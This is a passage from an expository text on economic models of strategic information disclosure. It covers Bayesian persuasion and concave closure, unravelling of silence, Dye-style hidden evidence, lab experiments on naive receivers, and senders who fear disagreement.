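The fall from v(a) to v(b) then works out at 3/2 whatever a is. A fall of 3/2 over a distance of 1/2 is a slope of −3, so −2 − 4a = −3, which gives a = 1/4 and b = 3/4. The closure is

V(p) = v(p) when p is at most 1/4 or at least 3/4

V(p) = 1.125 − 3p in between

The decision-maker should reveal nothing when p is below 0.25 or above 0.75. When p is between those values, it should choose a signal that moves everybody's belief to either 0.25 or 0.75. If p is 0.5, a test that is right three times in four does this.

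| At p = 0.5 | Value of decision | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reveal everything | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Split to 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 | −0.375 |

The imperfect test captures half of the benefit to the decision for a quarter of the extra penalty.

For other weights, the same derivation puts the ends of the bridge at 1/2 − 1/(2λ) and 1/2 + 1/(2λ). If λ is 1 or less, the bridge covers every belief and the decision-maker should reveal everything. At λ = 4, it runs only from 0.375 to 0.625. The bridge never disappears, because someone who is exactly undecided gains from even slight evidence, and the penalty for a slight change in belief is much smaller than that gain. At p = 0.2, silence beats full revelation once λ passes 1.25, but it is the best of all rules only when λ is at least 1.67.

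These results don't depend on which position the decision-maker announced. If it had announced a probability of harm c instead of 0, the penalty would be 2(p − c)², which differs from 2p² only by a linear function of p, and a signal doesn't change the average of a linear function. Revealing a signal hurts the decision-maker because it can't change its announced position. If it could freely restate its belief after every result, it would never be penalized for a gap between its announcement and its belief, and it would welcome every test.

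### The general condition

Write D(p) for the value of the best action at belief p and C(p) for the penalty, so that the payoff is D(p) − C(p). A signal is then worth

(average of D after the signal − D before) − (average of C after the signal − C before)

Each action's expected value is a straight line in p, and the decision's value D is the highest of these lines at each p. D is therefore convex, so the first bracket is never negative, in line with Good's theorem. The second bracket is positive only if the penalty curves upward somewhere between the possible posteriors. So information helps unless the penalty is convex enough to outweigh the convexity of D.

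With three penalties that all cost 2 when the outside party is certain of harm, the totals at p = 0.2 are as follows.

| Penalty | Shape | Reveal nothing | Reveal everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2p² | convex | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 2p | straight | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2√p | concave | −0.29 | 0.40 |

The right-hand column never changes, because full revelation takes belief to 0 or 1 and the three penalties are equal at those values. The straight-line penalty averages 0.40 whether or not anyone runs the test, so the decision-maker keeps the full gain of 0.20 from a better decision. Even a very heavy penalty gives no reason to hide anything if it rises in proportion to belief, as damages would if a court awarded them according to the probability of harm. The concave penalty is 0.89 even at a modest suspicion, so the test both improves the decision and lowers the expected penalty. Such a penalty might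 apply to an official whose reputation suffers at the first doubt and has little left to lose after that.

With a squared penalty, the second bracket equals λ times the variance of the posterior. This variance is the amount by which the signal is expected to reduce uncertainty, if p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. The decision-maker therefore behaves as though it had to pay for the test in proportion to what it expected to learn. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) show that the concave closure still identifies the best signal when signals actually cost money in this way.

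### People whose beliefs affect them directly

The outside party can be the person receiving the information. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, ask how a well-meaning adviser should inform somebody whose wellbeing depends on their beliefs as well as on what happens to them. A painful belief enters the payoff as a penalty does, so the adviser can use the concave closure too.

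An earlier version, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), includes a person who dislikes certainty and must guess whether something is true. The guess can be any number from 0 to 1, and the person loses the square of its error. The best guess is p, which leaves an expected loss of p(1 − p). If the person also gets a comfort of λp(1 − p) from not knowing, the total payoff is (λ − 1)p(1 − p). This is convex when λ is below 1, so the person wants to know everything, and concave when λ is above 1, so the person wants to know nothing. Apart from a linear term, the comfort is the same penalty λp² as before. But the guess can adjust a little to every piece of news, whereas the harmful activity can only continue or stop. This smooth adjustment leaves no dent in the curve, so there is no middle range of beliefs where a partial signal is best.

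Another of their cases is a politician who campaigned on a belief and loses votes in proportion to how far she later moves from it. Suppose she decides about the harmful activity and campaigned on a probability of 0.2, which is also her prior. Finding out the truth gives her an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.32λ and not asking gives 0.6, so she should find out only if λ is below 0.625. Partial inquiry can't beat both options, because her payoff is convex on each side of 0.2, so any result that moves her belief should move it to certainty. The penalty consists of straight lines, like the one that did no harm in the table above, but these lines meet at her prior, so she loses votes whichever way the news moves her.

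Doctors face a harder version of the problem, because a patient may want to hear only good news, but a doctor who passes on only good news reveals bad news by saying nothing. In Lipnowski and Mathevet's solution, the doctor recommends the most aggressive treatment available to every ill patient and to some healthy ones, so the recommendation does not prove that a patient is ill. In their numbers, the treatment can go only 60% of the way to what an ill patient needs, and the comfort of uncertainty has a weight of 1/2. If half of 100 patients are ill, the doctor should clear about 41 of the 50 healthy patients and recommend treatment to the remaining 59 patients. Each of those 59 then knows they have about an 85% chance of being ill. About nine healthy people undergo treatment, which in their example might mean giving up smoking but could be much worse. The calculation accounts for this harm,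 but few patients would agree to the rule if someone explained it to them.

Lipnowski and Mathevet also prove that when a person dislikes information but can use it, the adviser can do no better than to recommend an action. The best signal for the harmful activity does this, with a result of 0.25 meaning "continue" and a result of 0.75 meaning "stop". Any further detail would add to the penalty without changing what anybody does.

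Some people's attitude to news depends on how optimistic they already are. *Information Greenhouse* (2024), on people who avoid medical tests, includes a payoff curve that is concave at pessimistic beliefs and convex at optimistic ones. With this curve, silence is better than full disclosure when the chance of good news is 1/4, but worse when it is 3/4.

### Failure that nobody can undo

Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, looks for a source of concave payoffs that does not depend on people's tastes. In Kirk's models, a default or a revolt ends the game for good, and people switch abruptly to the behaviour that causes it once their beliefs cross a threshold. Kirk argues that this makes the probability of survival concave in beliefs near the threshold, so more precise information makes collapse more likely and the players would agree beforehand on a noisier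 signal. In one application, a colonial power cannot observe how stable its colony is. It commits to vague monitoring to keep a stray reading from prompting the heavy taxation that would set off a revolt.

If survival is concave in beliefs, Jensen's inequality implies that revealing the signal can't improve a plant's chance of survival on average. Suppose a plant stays open with probability √(1 − p), where p is the believed probability that it is harmful. At p = 0.36, silence keeps it open 80% of the time and full revelation only 64%.

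But an abrupt threshold does not produce a concave curve. Suppose a regulator closes the plant permanently once it thinks harm is more likely than not. At p = 0.3, the plant is certain to stay open under silence and would close 30% of the time under full revelation, so silence is better, as Kirk's argument predicts. At p = 0.6, the plant is certain to close under silence and would stay open 40% of the time under full revelation. The best signal, which moves the regulator's belief to either 1/2 or 1, would keep it open 80% of the time. This is the same as the prosecutor's problem, with the regulator in place of the judge.

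Kirk's proof replaces the sudden drop with a kink where the slope of the survival curve rises. Kirk calls the resulting curve concave, but a rising slope makes it convex at the kink. The curve for the harmful activity has the same kind of kink at 1/2, where revealing information helps. So Kirk's case for opacity holds for a decision-maker that the outside party still trusts, but not for one already on the wrong side of the threshold, because news can't make its position worse.

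### What the method assumes

The concave closure works in this form only if everyone starts with the same prior. Otherwise, as with the doctor and the court, the two parties expect different results from the same test. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) covers that case. The outside party must also know how the signal works and update by Bayes' rule. For example, a judge who took the prosecutor's investigation at face value would be much easier to persuade, and one who distrusted everything a prosecutor brought could not be persuaded.

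The decision-maker must be able to choose any signal, but most tests are imperfect. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle this by treating the result of the best available test as the unknown fact and asking how much of that result to reveal. For the harmful activity at p = 0.5, suppose the best test is right only 60% of the time. It can move belief no further than 0.4 or 0.6, and revealing its result in full gives −0.42, which is worse than the −0.375 from the ideal split but better than silence.

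Commitment is the most important assumption, because the outside party has to be sure that the decision-maker will keep to its rule. Lipnowski and Mathevet point out that the law sometimes enforces this commitment. Where patients have a right to see their laboratory results, a doctor can still choose which tests to order but must reveal the results.

In other cases the outside party can observe the rule at work. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, describes Edward Lazear's model of speed traps. Suppose ten police cars patrol 100 miles of road, speeding is worth $20 a mile to a driver, and the fine is $100. If the cars move around at random, drivers expect to pay $10 a mile and speed everywhere. If the cars always park on the same ten miles, drivers slow down only there. If the cars move at random within a 50-mile stretch that drivers know about, the expected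 fine there is $20 a mile, just enough to make drivers obey the limit on the whole stretch. Drivers learn the pattern by using the road, so the police cannot easily depart from it.

Researchers who register a plan before they see their data are also trying to commit themselves. Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, notes that about a third of economists who run randomised trials submit such plans, but that a researcher can rarely enforce one alone. A journal or sponsor would have to require every planned result and refuse any other. In Orzach's model, researchers who care strongly about seeming unbiased can then all commit to publishing everything, because the reader would take any other plan as a sign of bias. Commitment thus allows more openness here, whereas it allows silence in the harmful-activity example.

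Without commitment, V(p) is only an upper limit on the sender's payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating can give the sender more, whatever its power to commit. According to *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), even a sender who faithfully publishes one experiment can get less than V(p) if it cannot promise not to run others in private and the receiver is unsure what the sender is capable of.

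With the harmful activity, the decision-maker also has a motive to break its rule, as the doctor with a clean result did. At p = 0.2, if it secretly ran the test and found no harm, its payoff would be 1.00 from publishing the result and 0.92 from keeping quiet.

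## Can silence work once the outside party expects it?

An outside party that expects the decision-maker to publish a clean result will treat silence as a sign that the result may not be clean. Whether silence still helps the decision-maker depends on what the outside party thinks explains it.

### How silence unravels

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked this reasoning through to its conclusion in 1981. Suppose an inspector has given every restaurant in a town a hygiene grade from 1 to 5, and each grade is equally common. An owner can post the grade in the window or leave the window empty, but cannot post a false grade. Every owner wants customers to expect as high a grade as possible.

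If customers drew no conclusion from an empty window, they would expect the average grade, 3. Owners with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by posting their grades. Once they did, an empty window would mean a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so owners with a 3 would post too. That would leave the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so owners with a 2 would also post. This process, called *unravelling*, ends with empty windows only at restaurants with a 1, and customers know it.

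The argument holds even if these rounds never actually happen. Customers judge every silent owner by the average of the silent group, and the best owner in the group can beat that average by posting. So a silent group with more than one grade in it can't last.

In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) distinguish two claims about full disclosure. The weaker claim is that full disclosure is one stable outcome. This holds if the outside party assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent, because then nobody gains by staying silent. The stronger claim is that no other outcome is stable, which requires that someone in every silent group would strictly gain by disclosing.

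A test of the harmful activity has only two possible results, so unravelling takes one step. Suppose p is 0.2 and everyone knows that the decision-maker has run a perfect test. The decision-maker publishes the result if it is clean, so silence can only mean harm. Its average payoff is 0.40, the same as if it had promised to reveal everything. A binding and visible promise not to test gave 0.52, so being able to commit raises the average payoff by 0.12.

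Quietly not running the test does not restore the payoff of 0.52. Suppose the outside party cannot see whether anyone ran the test, and at first takes silence to mean that no one did. A decision-maker who tests in secret publishes a clean result and gets 1.00. After a bad result, stopping would reveal it and bring the full penalty of 2, so the decision-maker does better to say nothing and carry on, losing 1 from the harm and 0.08 from the penalty. The average payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.08, or 0.584, which is more than 0.52, so the decision-maker tests. The outside party comes to expect this, and the payoff ends up at 0.40 anyway. Silence would work only if the test cost more than 0.064, the gain from testing in secret.

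### Why some silence survives

Silence fails for restaurant owners because everyone knows they have a grade. The accounting researchers Ronald Dye (1985) and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) asked what happens when the outside party isn't sure that any evidence exists. Suppose a firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the manager wants investors to estimate it as highly as possible. The manager has proof of the value with probability q, and a manager without proof can't prove that they have none.

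The manager shows any value above some threshold t and hides the rest. Silence then comes from two groups: the 1 − q who have nothing, whose firms are worth 1/2 on average, and the qt who are hiding something, whose firms average t/2. Investors who hear nothing estimate

[(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / (1 − q + qt)

A manager whose firm is worth exactly t must be indifferent between showing and hiding, so this estimate has to equal t. Multiplying out gives

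qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

The threshold is 0.41 when q is 0.5 and 0.24 when q is 0.9. It is still 0.09 when investors are 99% sure that the manager has proof, so managers with worse news than that can still gain by hiding it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, prove for a more general version of the model that this threshold also produces the lowest estimate that silence can lead to. Hiding less would raise the estimate because a larger share of silent managers would really have no proof, and hiding more would raise it because better firms would join the silent group.

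The same doubt can lead the decision-maker to continue a harmful activity. Suppose the outside party thinks there is an even chance that the decision-maker has run the test. Silence then raises its belief in harm from 0.2 to 1/3, because some silent decision-makers are hiding a bad result. A decision-maker who knows that the activity is harmful loses 1.22 by carrying on in silence and 2 by stopping, so it carries on. The loss from suspicion becomes large enough to make it stop only when the outside party is about 90% sure that there was a test.

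Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that disclosure costs also protect silence, even if everyone knows that the manager has proof. Kartik and colleagues mention lawyers' fees for sorting and redacting documents, and the drinks company whose list of ingredients would tell competitors its recipe. If disclosure costs c, a manager at the threshold gets t − c by showing the value. Silence now comes only from firms worth less than t, which average t/2. Setting the two equal gives

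t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

When firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and disclosure costs 0.1, the bottom fifth of firms stay silent and investors value them at 0.1. If disclosure costs 0.5 or more, no firm discloses. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) gives the condition for other distributions of value.

Managers as a group would have been better off if they had all promised to stay silent. Investors' estimates average 1/2 whatever anyone discloses, so when 80% of managers pay 0.1 to prove their value, the average payoff across all managers falls by 0.08. The managers who pay do so because investors would otherwise assume their firms were among the worst.

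### Do people read silence sceptically?

Unravelling also requires the outside party to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or stayed silent, and the receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, senders should show everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers should take silence to mean 1. But senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent. This mistake tended to fade when players received feedback after each round.

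In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth (2019) repeated the version without feedback with 303 participants over 30 rounds, pairing each sender with two receivers. In one variant, the receivers could discuss their guesses over a chat program for up to a minute. In another, the instructions described a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. Displaying the rating is voluntary in England but compulsory in Wales and Northern Ireland.

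| | Baseline | With discussion | Restaurant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who showed a 1 | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| Showed a 2 | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Showed a 3 | 63% | 69% | 63% |
| Showed a 4 | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| Showed a 5 | 90% | 87% | 95% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| Average number actually hidden | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.82 |

Neither discussion nor a familiar setting made much difference. Receivers guessed too high, but only by about 0.3. Their guesses were much closer to the truth than 1, the guess theory predicts, because so many senders were hiding 2s and 3s.

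So the senders deserve a good part of the blame. Under the experiment's payoff rule, a sender with a 3 earned about 57 points by showing it and about 28 by hiding it if receivers made the average baseline guess, yet more than a third of senders with a 3 stayed silent. Hiding a 2 made more sense because the average guess after silence was higher than 2.

In *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) removed gullible receivers by using a formula to pay every silent worker the average productivity of the silent. Participants played the workers, who could pay to reveal their productivity. In an earlier experiment of this kind, only slightly more than half revealed, against a prediction of 83%. The researchers suspected that middling workers fail to foresee that better workers will reveal and so lower the average for those who don't. They therefore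 let participants see one another's current choices for five minutes and freely change their own. When disclosure also had a low cost, 95% revealed. Unravelling seems to stall when people have to predict others' disclosures rather than watch them.

Making silence more conspicuous can increase disclosure without making receivers more suspicious. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) gave some senders two secret numbers, so that a receiver might see one number next to a blank. These senders showed 1s and 2s 33.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% for senders with a single number, because they expected receivers to become suspicious. But receivers' guesses after silence stayed near 3, the average of all the numbers.

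Other information can make receivers worse off. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public signal correlated with the secret. The more favourable the signal, the less senders disclosed and the higher receivers guessed after silence. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal, and the loss was largest at intermediate correlations, where the signal was good enough to sway them but too noisy to replace the undisclosed number. A decent reputation might have the same effect for a firm with something to hide.

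When a group decides whether to disclose, the outside party also has to work out who withheld the evidence. Avoyan and Onuchic (2025) find in *Disclosure in Groups* that evaluators are generally sceptical of a group's silence, but which members they hold it against depends on how the group makes its decision.

Most of these participants were playing for small sums, often without learning how they had done. A regulator that inspects the same firms every year is more like the players who got feedback, while a jury is more like those who didn't, because it hears one case and may never find out what information the silent party had. Ordinary buyers also have trouble learning what silence conceals, and sellers seem to know it. Benndorf and colleagues cite a study of American food labels which found that, before labelling became compulsory, every low-fat product carried a nutrition label but less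 healthy products often did not.

### How the option of silence distorts the choice

Someone who can hide bad outcomes has a reason to gamble. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018), in *Disclosure and Choice*, study a manager who picks a project, may later receive proof of how it turned out, and wants investors to think well of it in the meantime. One project always yields 4. The other yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. Investors cannot see which project the manager picked or whether the manager has proof.

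Suppose investors expect the safe project, and the manager gets proof of the project's value half of the time. Investors then value the project at 4 when the manager shows nothing. A manager who secretly picks the risky project can show a 6 and hide a 0, which raises investors' average estimate to 4.5, so the manager no longer prefers the safe project.

Investors can work this out too. If they expect the risky project, they value a silent manager's project at 2 on average, because silence is more likely to hide a 0. A manager who went back to the safe project would show a 4 half of the time and otherwise get 2, for an average of 3. The risky project also gives 3, so the manager gains nothing by going back, and loses by it if proof is any less likely. The manager therefore gets 3 on average instead of the 4 that was available, even though investors are not fooled.

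The cause is again the shape of the manager's payoff. Silence puts a floor under investors' estimate, while good outcomes can still raise it, so the payoff is flat for low outcomes and then rises. This convex payoff rewards a wider spread of outcomes. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the manager's resulting loss can be arbitrarily close to half of the best achievable payoff, but no more than half. In their example, the manager cares only about what investors think. If proof arrives half of the time, a manager who puts at least a third of the weight on the project's real yield has no reason to abandon the safe project.

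A rival who can disclose outcomes can correct the decision-maker's tendency to take too much risk, or reverse it. If only a challenger can disclose the outcome, such as the opponent of a politician seeking re-election, the decision-maker becomes too cautious, because the challenger may reveal any bad outcome and will hide the good ones. If both can disclose and have evidence equally often, the two effects cancel and the choice is efficient. Compulsory disclosure also restores the efficient choice, as does any other arrangement in which the chance that information comes out doesn't depend on its content.

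### When silence does as well as a promise

In some settings the decision-maker can stay silent without committing to it in advance. If a buyer proves exactly how much a product is worth to her, the seller will charge her that much, so she has no reason to reveal the exact value.

Suppose a buyer's value for a product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the product costs the seller nothing to make. Without disclosure, the seller charges 0.50 and earns 0.25 on average, while the buyer gains 0.125 on average. Suppose instead that buyers who value the product below 0.50 prove that and nothing more. The seller then charges them 0.25 and everybody else 0.50, which raises the average buyer's gain to 0.156 and the seller's average revenue to 0.31. High-value buyers can't get the discount because they can't prove a false claim. If a low-value buyer tries to get a lower price by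 proving that her value is below 0.3, the seller suspects it is 0.3 and charges that.

Ali and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, voluntary disclosure can come as close as one likes to any result that a binding rule could deliver. First, nobody strictly gains by proving everything. Second, for every possible message, the outside party could hold a suspicion bad enough that nobody able to send the message would benefit from sending it. Third, the possible facts form a continuous range, and the outside party's payoff is free of certain jumps.

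A binding rule can treat identical cases differently, as the prosecutor's best investigation did with innocent defendants. A person deciding case by case will do that only when indifferent. The continuous range matters because dividing the cases into many thin slices and treating neighbouring slices differently has almost the same effect.

The harmful activity doesn't meet the first assumption, because a decision-maker with a clean result strictly gains by proving it. Most people who fear disagreement are probably in that position, since the point of showing good evidence is to get the outside party to agree. The theorem fits bargaining and insurance better, but even there it shows only that the good outcome can occur. The same game has other equilibria that leave the informed person worse off than if disclosure were impossible. Ali and colleagues apply this to genetic tests, which a 2008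 law bars American health insurers from using to set contracts. Letting customers volunteer their results could help or hurt them, depending on which equilibrium the market reaches.

### When several people hold evidence

Courts and regulators often hear from several parties and may hope that one will reveal what another hides. Kartik and colleagues find that this depends on whether speaking or staying silent is more burdensome. In their model, each sender may or may not have evidence, the senders' evidence is independent given the truth, and each wants to push the outside party's belief up or down. If sending messages carries no burden, a second sender doesn't change what the first discloses, because the first wants to leave the best impression possible whatever anyone else says afterwards.

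Costs change this because, as described earlier, when two people disagree, each expects new evidence to move the other's belief closer to their own. In the example where firms pay 0.1 to disclose, a manager on the threshold knows that the firm is worth 0.2, but investors would value it at 0.1 if the manager stayed silent. If somebody else may also produce evidence, the manager expects it to correct part of that error for free, so paying to disclose is less attractive. Each sender's disclosure therefore discourages the other's.

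Penalties for hiding have the opposite effect. Suppose a manager who hides proof can expect a fine of 0.1, and investors think there is an even chance that the manager has proof. The threshold in Dye's model then drops from 0.41 to 0.32, and investors value a silent firm at 0.42. At the threshold, a silent firm is now valued above its worth, and its manager expects another party's evidence to reduce the excess. That makes hiding less attractive, so each sender's disclosure encourages the other's. A fine of 0.5 would end the hiding. One real penalty came in January 2015, when the American road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

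When disclosure is costly, adding a sender can leave the outside party worse informed, even if the new sender wants the opposite verdict. Lowering the cost of disclosure can do the same. Kartik and colleagues see this as a reason for caution about adversarial trials, which people often defend by arguing that each side will reveal what the other hides. The result depends on the senders holding different evidence, and the argument for having opposing senders is stronger if both have seen the same document.

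### Reading silence against the decision-maker

The outside party's most direct response to silence is an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that whatever the decision-maker failed to produce was unfavourable. If everybody knows that the evidence exists, this assumption has no downside, because anyone with a result better than the worst will disclose it.

In Dye's model, where the evidence may not exist, a court makes its estimates less accurate if it tries to deter silence by announcing a harsher reading of it than the facts support. Suppose the court wants to minimize squared error and can fix beforehand the value it will assign to a silent firm. The best value solves the same equation as the threshold, so with q at 0.5 it is 0.41, the value the court would have inferred anyway. Assigning 0 would persuade every manager with proof to disclose, but the court would badly undervalue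 the firms of the half who have none, and its average squared error would rise from 0.057 to 0.167. Ali and colleagues cite other research on evidence in which the party receiving it gains nothing from commitment.

This assumes the supply of evidence is fixed. If harsh treatment of silence made managers keep better records, q would rise, and assigning 0 would be worthwhile once more than about 83% of them had proof. So the case for a severe inference is strongest where anyone could easily have obtained the evidence, such as a routine log, and weak where people often lack evidence through no fault of their own.

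### Presuming in favour of disclosure

A rule can also require the decision-maker to justify silence. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose one in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* for organisations that use algorithms to make decisions such as who gets a loan or a job. These organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that applicants would game a system they understood, or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both can happen, but argue that the organisation acts on the public's behalf and may use the same arguments to hide bias or carelessness.

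Their proposal starts with information that is safe to publish, namely how often the system errs in each direction and for which groups. Suppose a lender's system often turns down people who would have repaid but rarely approves people who default, or makes far more mistakes about one group than another. Either pattern would create a presumption that the lender must disclose more, which the lender could rebut with a good explanation. The lender could make further disclosures in stages and to different audiences, so a regulator might see design details that applicants and competitors would not.

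The proposal is attractive because the outside party doesn't need to guess what silence means. It first sees a signal that is easy to provide, and demands the information that is harder to provide only when the signal looks bad. But the signal is not always available. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate part of its own error record. An organisation could also make lopsided errors look balanced by making more mistakes on the side where it used to do well. Groups can differ for innocent reasons, so the presumption has to be rebuttable, but that gives the organisation another chance to argue for secrecy. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice.

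### Choosing to see less

The outside party may also learn more by looking less closely. In *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer 2020), a chief operating officer must decide whether to close a branch, which is viable with probability 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and decides whether to buy new equipment, which makes sense only if the branch is viable. The manager gets 2 points if the branch stays open and 1 point for the right equipment decision. The officer wants only to make the right decision about closing.

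If the officer can see the purchase, the manager of a failing branch buys equipment to make it look healthy, because staying open is worth more to the manager than getting the purchase right. Since every branch buys, the officer learns nothing from the purchase, keeps them all open, and is right 2/3 of the time.

Now suppose a neutral middle manager sits between them, who always reports "fine" when the branch bought equipment, and reports "fine" or "bad" with equal chances when it did not. The manager of a failing branch gets 2 for sure by buying, and 3 or 1 with equal chances by not buying. Both average 2, so there is no longer a reason to pretend. Failing branches stop buying, half of them get a "bad" report, and the officer closes those. The officer is now right 5/6 of the time, and nobody wastes money on equipment. Whitmeyer proves that, when the outside party has only two actions to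 choose from, obscuring the information in a well-designed way does as well as a binding promise about how to react to everything it might see.

The arrangement is vulnerable because the report is vague. After a "fine" report, the officer would want to ask the middle manager what really happened, and if the branch manager expects that question, everyone goes back to buying equipment. A company may be able to refrain from asking. But a court with the power to demand documents can hardly promise not to use it, and a regulator that deliberately left half of the failing branches open would have to justify that decision after an accident.

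Whitmeyer and Zhang model the earlier stage, when the decision-maker is still gathering evidence, and find that the outside party never does better by watching this stage and often does worse. Watching lets the decision-maker prove that it has gathered nothing, so it gathers nothing and isn't penalized for its silence. The same happens in the example of the harmful activity. If the outside party can see that nobody ran the test, the decision-maker keeps its 0.52 and nobody learns whether the activity is harmful. If the outside party can't see this, the decision-maker runs the test and stops the activity in the one case in five where it is harmful. An outside party that can order the test doesn't need to avoid watching, but one that can only watch may do better not to.

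## Which evidence does someone who fears disagreement keep back?

Someone who fears disagreement chooses what to hide according to who is listening, because the same evidence may bring one listener closer to agreement and move another further from it. By contrast, a manager who wants investors to think well of a firm hides bad news, and investors know which news is bad.

In *Disliking to disagree*, Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann (2026) model a *sender* who may hold a reading about some unknown quantity and can show it to a *receiver* or stay silent, but can't fake it. As in Dye's model, the receiver isn't sure that the sender has a reading, so a sender who has one can stay silent without giving that away. Both have normal priors, and each knows the other's. The priors may differ in their means, which the paper calls opinions, and in their variances. The person with the smaller variance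 is more confident and revises their beliefs less in response to evidence. The sender wants only for the receiver to perceive little disagreement.

### Perceived and actual disagreement

Write E_S(s) for the sender's estimate after a reading s, and E_R(s) for the estimate the receiver would form from the same reading. *Perceived disagreement* is the gap between these two that the receiver expects, given what the sender has shown:

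perceived disagreement = receiver's average of |E_S(s) − E_R(s)|

If the sender shows s, the receiver can calculate the gap. After silence, the receiver has to average the gap over the readings the sender might be hiding and the possibility that there is no reading, in which case the gap is the distance between the prior means.

*Actual disagreement* is the distance between the two people's estimates, which may rest on different information. Suppose everyone knows that the sender has a perfect reading but cannot pass it on. The receiver's estimate may be far from the sender's, yet perceived disagreement is zero, because the receiver knows that they would agree if they had both seen the reading. Khalmetski and colleagues chose to measure perceived disagreement to isolate the disagreement that more information could not remove.

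Evidence that people care about how much disagreement others perceive includes a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, in which people conformed less to a group's wrong answers if they gave their own answers privately. People can also have a material reason to fear disagreement. Suppose a board can let its chief executive pick a project, or pay c to learn what she knows and then pick one itself. Both want the best project. If the board delegates, its average loss is the square of the distance between the estimates that the two would form from the same evidence. The board therefore delegates if it expects that squared distance to be below c, and a chief executive who wants control shows only the evidence that makes the distance look small.

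### Which readings the sender shows

Return to the doctor and the court, but suppose the treatment is over, so the doctor has no dose left to choose. The doctor's prior for the ideal dose is N(0, 5), the court's is N(2, 30), and a blood reading has noise variance 20. Their responsiveness is 0.2 and 0.6, as before. After a reading s, the estimates are

doctor: 0.2s

court: 2 + 0.6(s − 2) = 0.8 + 0.6s

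and the gap between them is |0.8 + 0.4s|.

| Reading | Doctor's estimate | Court's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −2.4 | −6.4 | 4 |
| −7 | −1.4 | −3.4 | 2 |
| −2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The doctor and the court agree exactly after a reading of −2. As the reading moves away from −2 in either direction, the court's view shifts three times as much as the doctor's, so the gap between them grows without limit. The doctor always shows a reading between −7 and 3, because it leaves them no further apart than they were at the start.

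The doctor also shows some readings slightly outside that range. The court knows that silence may conceal an extreme reading, so silence makes it perceive a gap of more than 2. Let q be the chance that the doctor has a reading, and let h be the distance from −2 to either end of the range that the doctor shows. At the ends, the gap of 0.4h must equal the gap the court perceives after silence. This simplifies to

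(1 − q)(h − 5) = q × (average excess of |s + 2| over h)

where the average is the court's, and counts as zero any reading that the doctor would show.

| Chance of a reading | Readings shown | Perceived gap after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −7.0 to 3.0 | 2.01 |
| 10% | −7.3 to 3.3 | 2.11 |
| 50% | −8.8 to 4.8 | 2.73 |
| 90% | −12.9 to 8.9 | 4.37 |

Khalmetski and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is unique whenever the two people differ in confidence, and they call the range an opinion corridor. If the two are equally confident, they give each reading the same weight. Every reading then narrows the gap between their opinions to the same size, so the sender shows everything.

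The middle of the corridor is 2 milligrams from the doctor's prior mean and 4 from the court's. It is always closer to the more confident person's opinion, because evidence against that opinion moves the less confident person away from it and hardly moves the confident one. A doctor who is as likely as not to have a reading would show a reading of −6 but hide a reading of 6, even though the court's prior mean is higher than the doctor's. The −6 would move the court to −2.8 and the doctor to −1.2, whereas the 6 would move the court to 4.4 and the doctor to 1.2.

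A confident sender tends to show evidence that challenges the receiver's view and hide evidence that supports it. If the sender and the receiver, here a court, swapped priors, the gaps between their beliefs would be the same, but the sender would be the less confident one and would mostly hide evidence against the court's opinion. Both patterns come from the same wish to avoid disagreement, though the second looks like ordinary deference.

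### Who learns from whom

Khalmetski and colleagues prove that, if the sender's confidence is held fixed at any level different from the receiver's, the receiver's final estimate improves as their prior means move further apart.

If the doctor's prior mean were 2, like the court's, they would start with no gap between them, and any reading except 2 would open one. With a 10% chance of having a reading, the doctor would show only those between about 1.4 and 2.6, a range the court thinks a reading has about a 6% chance of falling in. The doctor whose prior mean is 0 shows readings between −7.3 and 3.3, which the court gives about a 48% chance. People who already disagree have more reason to disclose because silence leaves their disagreement in place.

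Differences in confidence have the opposite effect because they make the gap grow. A receiver learns more from a sender whose confidence is close to their own, as long as the two prior means differ.

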